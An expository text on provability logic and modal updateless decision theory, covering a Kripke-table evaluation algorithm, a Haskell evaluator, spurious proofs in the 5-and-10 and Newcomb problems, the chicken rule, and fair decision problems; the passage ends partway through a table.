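1. As a statement about numbers, □φ is true if and only if PA proves φ.
2. A closed formula has only one translation into arithmetic, so by the soundness theorem and Solovay's completeness theorem, PA proves φ if and only if GL does.
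3. GL proves φ if and only if φ is true at every world of the line.
4. That is the case if and only if □φ never turns false, so that its final value is "true".

The column for a closed formula φ therefore shows which theories prove or refute φ, as well as its final truth value. If φ is true in every row, PA proves it. If φ is true from row ℓ on, PA+ℓ proves it. If its final value is false, some PA+ℓ refutes it. The truth value of any given closed formula eventually stops changing, so adding a strong enough axiom ¬□^ℓ⊥ to PA decides it.

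### The algorithm

Suppose that a decision theory and a decision problem are given as lists of formulas. Starting at world 0, carry out these steps at each world:

1. Evaluate the boxes. At world 0 they are all true. At any later world, □φ is true if both □φ and φ were true at the previous world.
2. Evaluate the agent's formulas. They are fully modalized, so the values of the boxes are all they need.
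3. Evaluate the universe's formulas, using the boxes and the action from step 2.
4. Evaluate the formula inside each box, for use at the next world.
5. If no box will change at the next world, stop. The current action and outcome are the answer.

The order of steps 2 and 3 shows why a decision theory must be fully modalized. If a universe letter appeared outside a box in the agent's formulas, step 2 would need the result of step 3, which already depends on the result of step 2.

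The stopping rule is safe because the boxed formulas determine everything else at a world. If they all have the same values at worlds k and k+1, then so do the action, the outcome and the formulas inside the boxes, so nothing can change at world k+2 or later.

The computation takes at most about s² steps, where s is the number of symbols in the whole system. A box that turns false stays false, because the world that made it false is visible from every later world. With N different boxed subformulas, there are at most N worlds at which some box turns false, so the table needs at most about N+1 rows. Each row takes roughly s steps.

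In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and the agent searches PA for proofs of "if I take action i, then outcome level j". The agent makes eight searches and the predictor makes one, which gives nine boxed formulas. Computing the outcome therefore takes at most ten rows, far fewer than the 256 patterns of answers to the agent's searches.

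You can also read the fixed point from the table. The formula □^(n+1)⊥ ∧ ¬□^n⊥ is true only at world n, so a disjunction of such formulas can describe any finite set of worlds. If a formula is false at only finitely many worlds, it is equivalent to the negation of such a disjunction. The page *fixed point theorem of provability logic* uses this method for single equations, but it omits the negation sign from the formula for world n. It also states that n boxes give fewer than n exceptional worlds, when the correct bound is at most n. Its own example p ↔ ¬□p has one box and one exceptional world, world 0.

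### Small cases by hand

The first cases use cousin_it's basic agent, a ↔ □(a → o), which acts if PA proves that acting implies the desired outcome o. First let o = a, so that the agent gets what it wants by acting:

| World | □(a → o) | a | o | a → o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | true | true |

The truth value of the only boxed formula does not change, so the calculation stops here. The action a is true at every world, so it is equivalent to ⊤.

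Now let o = ¬a, so that the agent gets what it wants by not acting:

| World | □(a → o) | a | o | a → o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | true |

At world 0, □(a → o) is true by default, so the agent acts and does not get the outcome. Since a → o is false there, □(a → o) is false from world 1 on. The action is therefore true only at world 0, which makes a equivalent to □⊥. In reality the agent does not act, and it gets the outcome. PA does not prove o, because o is false at world 0. PA+1 does, because its theorems only have to hold from world 1 on.

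If o is ⊥, the column for a is the same and a is again □⊥, but the agent cannot get the outcome whatever it does. The same action formula can therefore occur in one universe where the agent succeeds and in another where it must fail.

These universes don't show why an agent might need PA+1. The earlier problem in which the best action depends on PA's consistency does. With a single action letter, its best outcome is o = (a ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (¬a ∧ □⊥). Compare an agent that searches PA, a ↔ □(a → o), with one that searches PA+1, a ↔ □_1(a → o):

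| World | □⊥ | a, searching PA | o, searching PA | a, searching PA+1 | o, searching PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | true |

At world 0, both agents act and fail to achieve the outcome. For the agent that searches PA, this failure makes its box false at every later world, so it never acts again. The agent that searches PA+1 disregards world 0 and continues to act, which is the right choice because PA is consistent.

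A program that implements □_ℓ directly as "true at all worlds from ℓ to k−1" can stop too early. Consider a ↔ □_1(a → ¬a). The formula □_1(a → ¬a) is true at worlds 0 and 1, because in both cases there are no worlds to check, and becomes false only at world 2. A program that stops when the first two rows match would wrongly report that the agent acts. To prevent this, the program can count □⊥, which is part of the definition of □_1, as one of the boxes. Since □⊥ changes at world 1, the calculation then continues.

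### Why this is fast when GL is not

Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Many complexity theorists believe some of these problems take more than polynomial time. The algorithm above takes only polynomial time, which seems to contradict that belief.

The two results concern different tasks. A formula with variables is provable in GL only if it is true at every world of every suitable tree, under every assignment of truth values to the variables. With n variables, a single world already has 2^n assignments. Deciding whether such a formula is provable is PSPACE-complete even with one variable, the case treated in *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom* (2004).

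When a theory and a decision problem are combined, their equations fix the value of every letter, including a₁ and u₁, at every world. The worlds form a single line, and each has only one assignment to compute.

In *A primer on provability logic*, Fallenstein worried about PSPACE-completeness but hoped the formulas of interest would be short enough for it not to matter. She also didn't know whether the techniques that worked for the Prisoner's Dilemma would extend to UDT. They do, because modal UDT combined with a universe is also a closed system of this kind.

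But polynomial time in the length of the formulas is not always fast, since the formulas can be very long. When the action letters stand for policies, each policy needs its own letter. An agent with two possible actions and ten possible observations has 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and each additional possible observation doubles that number.

Some questions about decision problems also remain hard in general. Checking that a problem has exactly one outcome for *every* agent, for example, requires proving a formula in which the action letters are variables. For one particular agent, it's enough to look at the table, because GL proves that exactly one outcome occurs if each row has exactly one true outcome.

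### The Haskell evaluator

Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes what modal agents do against one another. Barasz and colleagues used it as an additional check on the results in their Prisoner's Dilemma paper. One of those results concerns PrudentBot, an agent that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. The code is in a public GitHub repository named "provability".

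In a comment on cousin_it's post, Fallenstein had wished for an "interpreter" that would let people write UDT as a program with a halting oracle and then evaluate it through modal logic. In February 2015 she and Nate Soares added one to the repository, in a file named Program.hs. It's written in Haskell, a functional programming language, and it defines modal UDT in five lines. With the loop variables renamed for clarity, they are:

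```
udt level univ dflt = modalProgram dflt $
  mFor $ \outcome ->
    mFor $ \action ->
      mIf (boxk level (Var action %> univ outcome))
          (mReturn action)
```

The function takes three inputs: the number ℓ that specifies the proof system PA+ℓ, a universe, and a default action. The outer loop goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and the inner loop goes through the actions. For each pair, `Var action` stands for "the agent takes this action", `univ outcome` is the universe's formula for the outcome, and `%>` is implication. `boxk level` puts □_ℓ in front of the implication, so the condition in the fourth line means "PA+ℓ proves that if the agent takes this action, this outcome occurs". If the condition is true, `mReturn` makes this action the agent's choice. If the condition is false for every pair, the agent takes the default action.

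`modalProgram` translates the nested loops of a proof search into a list of modal formulas, one for each action, so the code never has to search for a proof. The formula for an action is true when some search for that action succeeds and all earlier searches fail. The default action's formula is also true when every search fails. The evaluator then only has to fill in the table. The definition is short, so it is easy to change the order of the loops or the proof system and see the effect.

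Fallenstein and Soares reported running the extended program on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that relies on proofs in PA. The result contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, and they then found a mistake in the proof. This is encouraging evidence for the program, but it's only one case. Fallenstein warned that they had written the code quickly, didn't guarantee that it was correct, and asked readers to check it.

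### Formal proofs and faithful formulas

A proof assistant, which checks every step of a formal proof, could provide a stronger guarantee. Researchers have formalized GL in several. Slides from the ITP School (2023) present a HOL Light library with the axioms of GL, its finite Kripke models, a proof system with labels for worlds, and a decision procedure. In 2021, Rajeev Goré, Revantha Ramanayake and Ian Shillito used Coq to formalize a proof that every theorem of GL has a derivation without the cut rule. FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, last updated on July 30, 2026, is a Lean 4 package on provability logics.

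All three projects are about the logic itself, and none lists decision problems or modal UDT among its topics. They could still help check the evaluator. One could read the closed formulas for the agent and the universe from a table, substitute them into the original equations, and use the HOL Light procedure to check whether GL proves the resulting equivalences. By the uniqueness of fixed points, a proof would confirm that the formulas are correct, even if the program that produced them had bugs.

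Neither the evaluator nor a proof assistant can check whether the formulas match the intended story. The table does expose some badly formed lists, such as the pair □a₁, □a₂, whose formulas are both true at world 0. But suppose the story has a predictor who searches for a proof of one-boxing, and someone writes a₁ instead of □a₁. The formulas then describe a predictor who runs the agent instead of reasoning about it. Every row of the table still has exactly one true outcome, so the table does not expose the mistake, and the calculation correctly solves a different problem.

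## The modal updateless agent and its defence against spurious proofs

The five lines of Haskell in the evaluator define modal UDT, the main agent that researchers have tested on modal universes. It looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, and if there is none, it tries the next-best outcome. An agent that reasons about its own choice can find valid proofs that are useless for deciding what to do. If PA proves that the agent won't do X, it also proves "if I do X, then Y" for every Y. Modal UDT's order of search prevents such proofs from causing a bad choice.

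### The procedure and its formula

Modal UDT searches PA+ℓ for proofs of Aᵢ → Uⱼ, going through the levels j from best to worst and, within each level, through the actions i in a fixed order. It takes the action i from the first search that succeeds, so the fixed order breaks ties between actions that provably lead to the same level. If the universe is so opaque that PA+ℓ proves none of these implications, the agent takes its default action, which is action 1 in Fallenstein's original definition.

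To turn the procedure into formulas, write S(j,i) for □_ℓ(Aᵢ → uⱼ), which means that the search for level j and action i succeeds. Then Aᵢ is a disjunction with one part for each level j, and that part is S(j,i) together with ¬S(j′,i′) for every earlier pair. The default action's formula has one more part, in which every search fails. With two actions, two levels and action 2 as the default, the formulas simplify to:

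- A₁ ↔ S(1,1) ∨ (¬S(1,2) ∧ S(2,1))
- A₂ ↔ ¬S(1,1) ∧ (S(1,2) ∨ ¬S(2,1))

Each formula is the negation of the other, so GL proves that the agent takes exactly one action. The same holds for any number of actions and levels, because either some search is the first to succeed or none succeeds.

A decision theory has to be fully modalized, meaning that every universe letter is inside a box. Here u₁ and u₂ occur only in the S(j,i), each of which begins with a box. The agent's letters A₁ and A₂ are inside the boxes too, so the fixed point theorem can eliminate them. The resulting formulas contain only universe letters, all still inside boxes.

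### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $10 bill or a $5 bill. There is no predictor and no uncertainty, so any sensible decision theory should recommend the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, describes a reasonable-looking agent that takes the $5.

The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and the $10 otherwise. One would expect the search to fail, since the $5 bill isn't worth more than the $10 bill. But let X be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

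1. Suppose that PA proves X. The agent then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it takes the $5.
2. In that case X is true. Its first half is true because the $5 bill pays $5. Its second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false statement implies anything.
3. PA can follow these two steps from the source code, so it proves □X → X.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and the agent takes the $5.

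Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It's a valid proof of a true sentence, but "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. PA also proves "if I take the $10, I get $10", but this agent takes the $5 as soon as any proof supports doing so.

The modal version is very short. Let f mean that the agent takes the $5. Then X is (f → f) ∧ (¬f → ⊥), which is equivalent to f. The other two sentences with x greater than y credit the $5 bill with $10, and both reduce to ⊥. Searching for them adds nothing, because if PA proves ⊥ it also proves f. The agent's equation is therefore f ↔ □f, with the solution ⊤:

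| World | □X | Action | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | take $5 | true |
| 1 | true | take $5 | true |

At world 0 every sentence counts as provable, so the agent takes the $5, which makes X true there. X is therefore still provable at world 1, where the agent takes the $5 for the same reason, and this repeats at every later world. If the agent took the $10 at any world, X would be false and the pattern would end, but the agent never does.

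Demski and Garrabrant stress that this mistake is stable. More thinking doesn't correct it, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the result. They also admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof but takes the $10 by default.

A more even-handed agent would look for a provable payoff for each bill and take the bill with the higher payoff. This agent can also fail, depending on the order in which it finds proofs. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) derives the failure for an agent that stops at the first payoff it can prove for each action. The derivation works only if PA can prove that the agent would find "if I take the $10, I get $0" before "if I take the $10, I get $10". Without some such condition, the same reasoning would also show that the agent takes the $10, and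 PA would be inconsistent.

Even an agent that checks every proof can also be misled by a spurious one if another program chooses which proofs it sees. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and gives an example with a malicious helper. The agent gets $5 for action 1 and $10 for anything else. The helper gives the agent a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The helper looks for a proof that action 1 yields $5 and that every alternative yields at most $5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

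According to the same work, this can happen by accident. Suppose the universe program runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof is then long because it has to cover the calculation, while the spurious proof doesn't and can stay short. A proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first.

### Modal UDT takes the $10

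For modal UDT, the levels of the 5-and-10 problem are $10, $5 and $0, and the last is impossible. The less favourable order for the agent is the one that lists taking the $5 first. With PA as the proof system, the table is:

| World | PA proves "$5 bill → I get $10" | PA proves "$10 bill → I get $10" | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | take $5 | $5 |
| 1 | false | true | take $10 | $10 |
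| 2 | false | true | take $10 | $10 |

At world 0 the first search succeeds, because everything is provable there. The agent takes the $5, having proved that doing so yields $10, but gets only $5. This makes that implication false at world 0, so it isn't provable at any later world. The second search always succeeds, since its implication is a tautology in this universe. The agent therefore takes the $10 from world 1 on, and in reality.

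The naive agent and modal UDT react in opposite ways to a proof that they will leave the $10 bill alone. Such a proof lets the naive agent conclude that the $10 bill is worthless, so it leaves the bill alone, as proved. Modal UDT starts its search with the best outcome. From the same proof, it would conclude that taking the $10 bill leads to that outcome, and it would take the bill before considering whether the bill might be worth $0.

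If the agent lists the $10 bill first, its first search succeeds at every world, so it always takes the $10. PA then proves that it takes the $10 and doesn't take the $5, and therefore that taking the $5 would yield $10. Modal UDT could find this spurious proof if it kept looking, but the proof has no effect here because the agent already has the best outcome.

### Newcomb's problem, world by world

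Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent is the list (⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥), where a₁ is one-boxing and a₂ is two-boxing. The first level, $1,001,000, is impossible, but the agent doesn't know this in advance, and its search begins with that level. If the agent searches PA and lists one-boxing first, the table is:

| World | □(A₁ → U₁) | □(A₂ → U₁) | □(A₁ → U₂) | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
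| 0 | true | true | true | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | false | true | true | two-box | $1,000 |
| 2 | false | false | true | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | false | false | true | one-box | $1,000,000 |

At world 0 the agent one-boxes because it can "prove" that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. But it gets only $1,000,000, so that implication is false at world 0 and can't be proved from world 1 on.

The only world visible from world 1 is world 0, where the agent one-boxed. At world 1 it therefore counts as provable that the agent does not two-box, and so also that two-boxing would yield $1,001,000. The agent acts on this and two-boxes. Since U₁ is ⊥ in this problem, □(A₂ → U₁) is another way of writing □¬A₂, so the agent takes the action because it has a proof that it won't.

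The agent two-boxes at world 1, which doesn't reduce its actual payoff because world 1 is not the real situation. But it does affect what PA can prove. Since "the agent doesn't two-box" is false at world 1, PA has no proof of it. From world 2 on, both searches for a proof of the impossible $1,001,000 payoff fail. The agent then finds the genuine proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it one-boxes. Neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that it will one-box, because its action at world 1 is a counterexample for both. PA+2 can, since its theorems only have to hold from world 2 on.

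The agent ends up one-boxing whichever action is listed first. If two-boxing comes first, the agent two-boxes at world 0 and one-boxes at every later world, though its reason for one-boxing changes. At world 1 it "proves" that it won't one-box, and at world 2 it has the genuine proof. Replacing PA by PA+ℓ only delays these steps. The agent then takes its first listed action at worlds 0 to ℓ, takes the other action at world ℓ+1 at the latest, and settles on one-boxing no later than world ℓ+2.

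Without the impossible levels, the problem is (a₁, a₂). The agent then first searches for a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. This search succeeds at every world, so the agent always one-boxes. It makes the same choice as before, but PA can now prove which choice it makes.

### Which spurious proofs are left

In the first version of his post, Slepnev (cousin_it) wrote that this design makes spurious implications unprovable, and left the proof to the reader as an easy exercise. Fallenstein replied in the comments that this wasn't quite right. Her counterexample was the 5-and-10 problem with the $10 listed first, where the agent provably takes the $10 and can therefore prove anything about taking the $5. She suggested the weaker claim that either the agent gets the highest possible outcome or it finds no spurious proofs. Slepnev agreed, and the post now claims only that spurious implications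 never lead to a suboptimal outcome.

The corrected claim is indeed easy to prove. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some action i. Then it also proves Aᵢ → U₁, so at least one search at the top level succeeds, and the agent takes the first action for which the search succeeds. PA proves only true statements, so the implication the agent acts on is true, and the agent gets the top outcome. Therefore, if the agent does not get the top outcome, PA doesn't rule out any of its actions, and no spurious proof can start from a ruled-out action. The argument also works for PA+ℓ, because its extra axiom is true.

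"Highest possible" here means the first level on the list, whether or not any agent can reach it. In the four-level version of Newcomb's problem, the first level is ⊥, which the agent can't reach, so there are no spurious proofs at all. Putting an impossible outcome at the top of the list gives the same guarantee in other problems.

Even given this claim, modal UDT does not always do well. If the outcome depends only on the action, and PA can prove which outcome each action leads to, the agent either gets the top outcome or compares non-spurious implications and picks the action with the best outcome. If PA can't prove this, the agent may have to fall back on its default action, and how well it does depends on the strength of its proof system. If the outcome also depends on what PA can prove about the agent, modal UDT can choose badly even when PA proves exactly one outcome for each action.

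### The explicit chicken rule

Taking an action because one has proved that one won't is known as "playing chicken with the universe". Modal UDT does it as a side effect of searching for the best outcome first. The earlier agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had a separate rule for it, as the first of three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
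2. For each action, find a payoff that the action provably leads to. If there is none for some action, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the code of the universe that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing yields $42. From these two statements, PA would prove that the agent doesn't one-box, and step 1 would then make the agent one-box or take some other action that PA had ruled out. Either way, PA would have proved something false. So the agent can find only the correct payoff for each action.

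When the modal version appeared, Slepnev remarked that the chicken rule was gone and that he couldn't remember why anyone had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the older agent looks for only one payoff per action. If it found a spurious one, it would never learn that there was a better one, so it had to rule out spurious proofs before it started. Modal UDT checks every combination of action and outcome. In the same discussion, Abram Demski described this as an implicit chicken rule, because an agent that can prove it won't take an action can also prove arbitrarily good results for that action, which gives it a reason to take that action.

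The two rules differ when the agent can reach the top outcome. With the explicit rule, PA never proves that the agent won't take an action, so when the agent faces the two bills, PA can't prove that it leaves the $5. With modal UDT and the $10 listed first, PA does prove this, but the agent never needs the proof.

### Why a good agent has to play chicken

Benson-Tilsen, who credits the rule to Vladimir Nesov, showed that no agent in a simple class can do without it, even though it looks like a patch.

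The agent has a provability oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. For each action, it stores the first payoff on the list that the action provably leads to, then it takes the action with the highest stored payoff. The universe is *transparent*, meaning that PA proves the true payoff of each action. Only two entries on each list matter, the first one and the true payoff. If PA proves that an action leads to a false payoff, then it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action, so every payoff is provable for the action and the agent stores the first one on the list. Otherwise the agent stores the true payoff.

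Suppose the list for the $10 bill begins with $0 and the list for the $5 bill begins with $5. The agent stores $0 for the $10 bill exactly when PA proves that it doesn't take that bill, and otherwise stores $10. It always stores $5 for the $5 bill. So it takes the $5 if and only if PA proves that it takes the $5. This is the naive agent's equation f ↔ □f again, so the agent ends up with $5.

The remedy is to start every list with a payoff higher than any real one, such as ∞. The agent can prove that an action yields ∞ only if it can prove that it won't take the action, and in that case it takes the action immediately. This is another form of the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible payoff, each list can start with that payoff instead. Modal UDT in effect does this by trying the best level first for every action.

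According to Benson-Tilsen, no other choice of first entries is safe in every universe. Suppose payoffs have no upper limit, and let A be the action whose list begins with the lowest number, say $7. In some universe, A pays $1,000 and another action, B, pays $100. If PA proves that the agent won't take A, the agent stores $7 for A. For B it stores either $100 or the first entry on B's list, which is at least $7 (ties need some care), so it doesn't take A. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $1,000.

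The same author later extended the result to a much wider class of agents. Such an agent may follow any procedure at all, provided that it learns about the universe only by asking the oracle whether a given action provably leads to a given payoff, and that it reaches a decision whatever answers it gets. In a transparent universe, one can predict its choice as follows:

1. Assume that the oracle answers yes to every question, and note which action the agent takes.
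2. From then on, let the oracle confirm only the true payoff of that action, and note what the agent does next.
3. Repeat until the agent takes an action for the second time. That action is its real choice.

These steps correspond to the rows of the Kripke table. In Newcomb's problem, modal UDT one-boxes, then two-boxes, then one-boxes again, so it one-boxes in reality. Each step before the last introduces a new action, so an agent with m actions needs at most m+1 rows in a transparent universe, however many outcomes there are.

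The uniqueness result follows from this procedure. Consider an agent that is optimal in every universe where payoffs are looked up in a table, with no upper limit on payoffs. Suppose that in one of these universes some action never comes up before the first repetition. The agent's behaviour then doesn't depend on what that action pays. If that payoff is raised above all the others, the agent will still ignore the action, so the agent is not optimal. An optimal agent must therefore play chicken against every action in turn, trying each one once at a stage where the oracle still "proves" that the agent won't take it. Only then does it take the action with the highest provable payoff. Only the order of the tests can vary, and it may depend on the payoffs of the actions already tested.

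Modal UDT with the $10 bill listed first does well without ever testing the $5, but this is not a counterexample, because its list of outcomes is finite. If an action provably leads to the best outcome, no other action can do better, so the agent does not need to test the others.

The theorem depends heavily on what the agent may try to prove. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the payoff depends only on the action, an agent could avoid the problem by proving what *other* programs would earn in its place. A program that always takes the $10 provably gets $10, and no proof about the agent's own behaviour can change that. This approach isn't used because the research is meant to explain how an agent could recognize copies of itself by deduction, which requires the agent to reason about its own output.

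Benson-Tilsen isn't entirely happy with the chicken rule either. An agent that uses it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it's unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. The rule can also mislead an agent about the action it is testing, as happens in a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. The uniqueness theorem covers only transparent universes. If the universe contains a second agent with a provability oracle, PA can't rule out that the second agent's searches all succeed, so PA often can't prove what any action leads to.

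## Fair universes: the problem each agent fails and the optimality theorem

A universe could pay a million dollars to agents with one particular source code and nothing to all others. Doing badly there isn't a flaw in a decision theory, since no action would have helped. Comparisons between decision theories therefore usually keep to *fair* problems, where an agent's outcome depends only on what it does. Every modal decision theory, including modal UDT, still fails some fair problem that a very simple rival solves. But for every fair problem, some version of modal UDT does as well as any agent can.

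### Fairness as a formula

Fallenstein turned the informal idea into a definition in November 2014. A decision problem P(a) is *provably extensional*, or fair for short, if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a and b are two lists of action letters, and a ↔ b is short for (a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ). P(a) ↔ P(b) is the same kind of conjunction over the levels. Under this condition, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. GL is decidable, so an algorithm can decide whether a given problem is fair.

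A problem is fair if no action letter occurs inside a box. The fairness formula is then a propositional tautology, because replacing a letter with another of the same truth value can't change the truth value of anything built from it with "and", "or" and "not". Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, (⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥), is fair for this reason, and so is the problem whose best level is (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □⊥). The condition isn't necessary, since a problem that contains □(a₁ → a₁) can still be fair, because that formula is true whatever a₁ is.

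It is tempting to think that every problem is fair. After all, formulas that GL proves equivalent are interchangeable everywhere, even inside boxes, as *A primer on provability logic* explains. But that rule requires a proof that the two formulas are equivalent, whereas fairness has to hold for any two agents whose actions merely happen to be the same. The problem (□a₁, ¬□a₁), where the agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both take action 1 but get different outcomes, is therefore not fair. If it were, GL would prove

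(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

Since □⊤ is always true, this simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, or "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency". That is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so GL can't prove it, because GL proves only true things. GL does prove the weaker □(p ↔ q) → (□p ↔ □q). So a predictor that reasons by proof treats two agents alike if PA can prove that they act alike.

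Fair problems have a simple structure. Write Pⱼ[i] for the closed formula that results from putting ⊤ for aᵢ and ⊥ for all the other action letters in Pⱼ(a). An agent takes exactly one action, and if that action is i, its list of formulas matches the list with ⊤ in place i. Fairness then gives it the outcome described by P₁[i], …, Pₙ[i]. So for any agent, Pⱼ(a) is provably equivalent to

(a₁ ∧ Pⱼ[1]) ∨ … ∨ (aₘ ∧ Pⱼ[m]).

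A fair problem is therefore a table with one row per action, like the classic puzzles, except that its entries can be any closed formulas, not just ⊤ and ⊥. Exactly one entry in each row is true. Let f(i) be the level of the true entry in row i. Every agent that takes action i gets level f(i), and the best result any agent can get is the best of f(1), …, f(m).

PA may be unable to prove what f(i) is. This makes the definition broader than cousin_it's use of "fair", which requires every choice to provably imply an outcome. GL has to prove only that the outcome depends on nothing but the action, not *how* it depends on the action, so an agent that searches for proofs can fail when it is hard to prove which outcome each action leads to.

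### drnickbone's problematic problems

In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone published *Problematic Problems for TDT*. TDT is timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT that also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the first problem, a truthful predictor tells the agent that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent one-boxed and nothing if it two-boxed.

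An agent that runs TDT reasons, as in Newcomb's problem, that its choice and the simulated agent's choice are the same, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, as does anyone else who works out that the simulated agent one-boxed. Box A could hold anything up to a million dollars, so these agents can get up to twice as much as TDT.

drnickbone contrasts this with a plainly unfair problem, called Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent itself runs TDT. In the simulation problem, nobody inspects the real agent. The boxes have the same contents for everyone, and the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

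Some readers still felt that the problem was rigged. One compared it to a predictor that pays $1,000 to agents that follow "alphabetic decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Any bad theory can win if the rules reward it by name. That comparison fits Discrimination better than the simulation problem, where a TDT agent that took both boxes by accident would also get $1,001,000. Another comment describes a version that does not single out TDT, in which the predictor tosses a coin and simulates a causal decision theorist on heads and a TDT agent on tails. On average the causal decision theorist gets $501,000 (the comment mistakenly says $500,500) and the TDT agent gets $500,000. If the TDT agent switched to two-boxing, both would get only $1,000.

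People also argued at length over whether a trivial edit could save TDT. Suppose two copies of the program, Alice and Bob, differ only in a source code comment that gives their name. If the predictor announces that it simulated Alice, then Alice must one-box, but Bob can tell that he is a different program and take both boxes. Modal agents can't do this. A modal decision theory is a list of formulas, and a comment in a program's code doesn't change the formulas that describe the program. By the uniqueness of fixed points, Alice and Bob provably take the same action. Even for ordinary programs, the edit doesn't help for long, because the predictor can simulate Bob instead.

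The story is easy to write as a modal problem with modal UDT in the role of TDT. Let B₁ and B₂ mean that the simulated agent one-boxes or two-boxes. With the four payoff levels of Newcomb's problem, the universe is

(a₂ ∧ B₁, a₁ ∧ B₁, a₂ ∧ B₂, a₁ ∧ B₂).

If the real agent is the simulated one, a and B are the same, and the list becomes (⊥, B₁, B₂, ⊥), which is the ordinary Newcomb problem. Modal UDT therefore one-boxes, as it does in that problem, and gets $1,000,000, while an agent that always two-boxes gets $1,001,000.

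### Constructing the evil problem

Fallenstein's formalization omits the boxes and the money and keeps only the feature that makes a decision theory fail. For any modal decision theory T(u) with at least two actions and two levels, the "evil" problem for T compares the agent's action with the action T takes on this same problem. The agent gets the best outcome if the actions differ and the second-best if they are the same.

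That description is circular, since the problem refers to what T does on the problem. The fixed point theorem takes care of this.

1. Let F(a, b) be the list whose first formula is ¬(a ↔ b), whose second is a ↔ b, and whose other formulas, if any, are ⊥. The letters b stand for T's action.
2. Find closed formulas B₁, …, Bₘ for which GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)). They exist because every universe letter in T is inside a box.
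3. Let the problem be P(a) = F(a, B).

Putting B into the slot gives P(B) = F(B, B), so step 2 means that B is what T does on P. The problem is also fair, because the letters a occur only outside boxes. B may contain many boxes, but it is a list of closed formulas that doesn't change with the agent in the slot.

The equation in step 2 simplifies because B ↔ B is a tautology, so F(B, B) is provably equivalent to (⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥). B can therefore be computed by finding what T does in a universe where the second-best outcome occurs regardless. T's behaviour there is arbitrary because it doesn't affect the outcome, and the evil problem then rewards every agent that behaves differently.

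So T provably gets the second-best outcome. A rival theory that takes action 2 if B₁ is true, and action 1 otherwise, provably gets the best one. A simpler rival that always takes the same action also succeeds, as long as that action is one T doesn't in fact take. Therefore, no modal decision theory is optimal on every fair problem.

### The evil problem for modal UDT in PA

Let T be modal UDT with PA as its proof system, two actions, two levels, and action 1 listed first. For this agent, U₁ is provably equivalent to ⊥, like the top level of Newcomb's problem. The last column shows the action that would get the best outcome at each world, which is the one this agent doesn't take.

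| World | □(A₁ → U₁) | □(A₂ → U₁) | Action of modal UDT in PA | Action that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | false | true | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | false | false | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | false | false | 1 | 2 |

At world 2, both top-level searches have failed, so the agent moves on to the second level. There, "if I take action 1, I get the second-best outcome" is provable, so the agent takes action 1. It therefore takes action 1 in reality too and gets the second-best outcome. The constant agent (⊥, ⊤), which always takes action 2, gets the best outcome.

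B₁, the statement that modal UDT in PA takes action 1, is false at world 1 and true at all other worlds. So neither PA nor PA+1 proves it, but PA+2 does.

We can place a stronger agent, modal UDT in PA+1, in the same universe. The problem is unchanged, and B₁ still describes the agent that searches PA.

| World | Action that pays best | □₁(A₁ → U₁) | □₁(A₂ → U₁) | Action of modal UDT in PA+1 | Outcome |
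|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | true | true | 1 | second-best |
| 1 | 1 | true | true | 1 | best |
| 2 | 2 | true | true | 1 | second-best |
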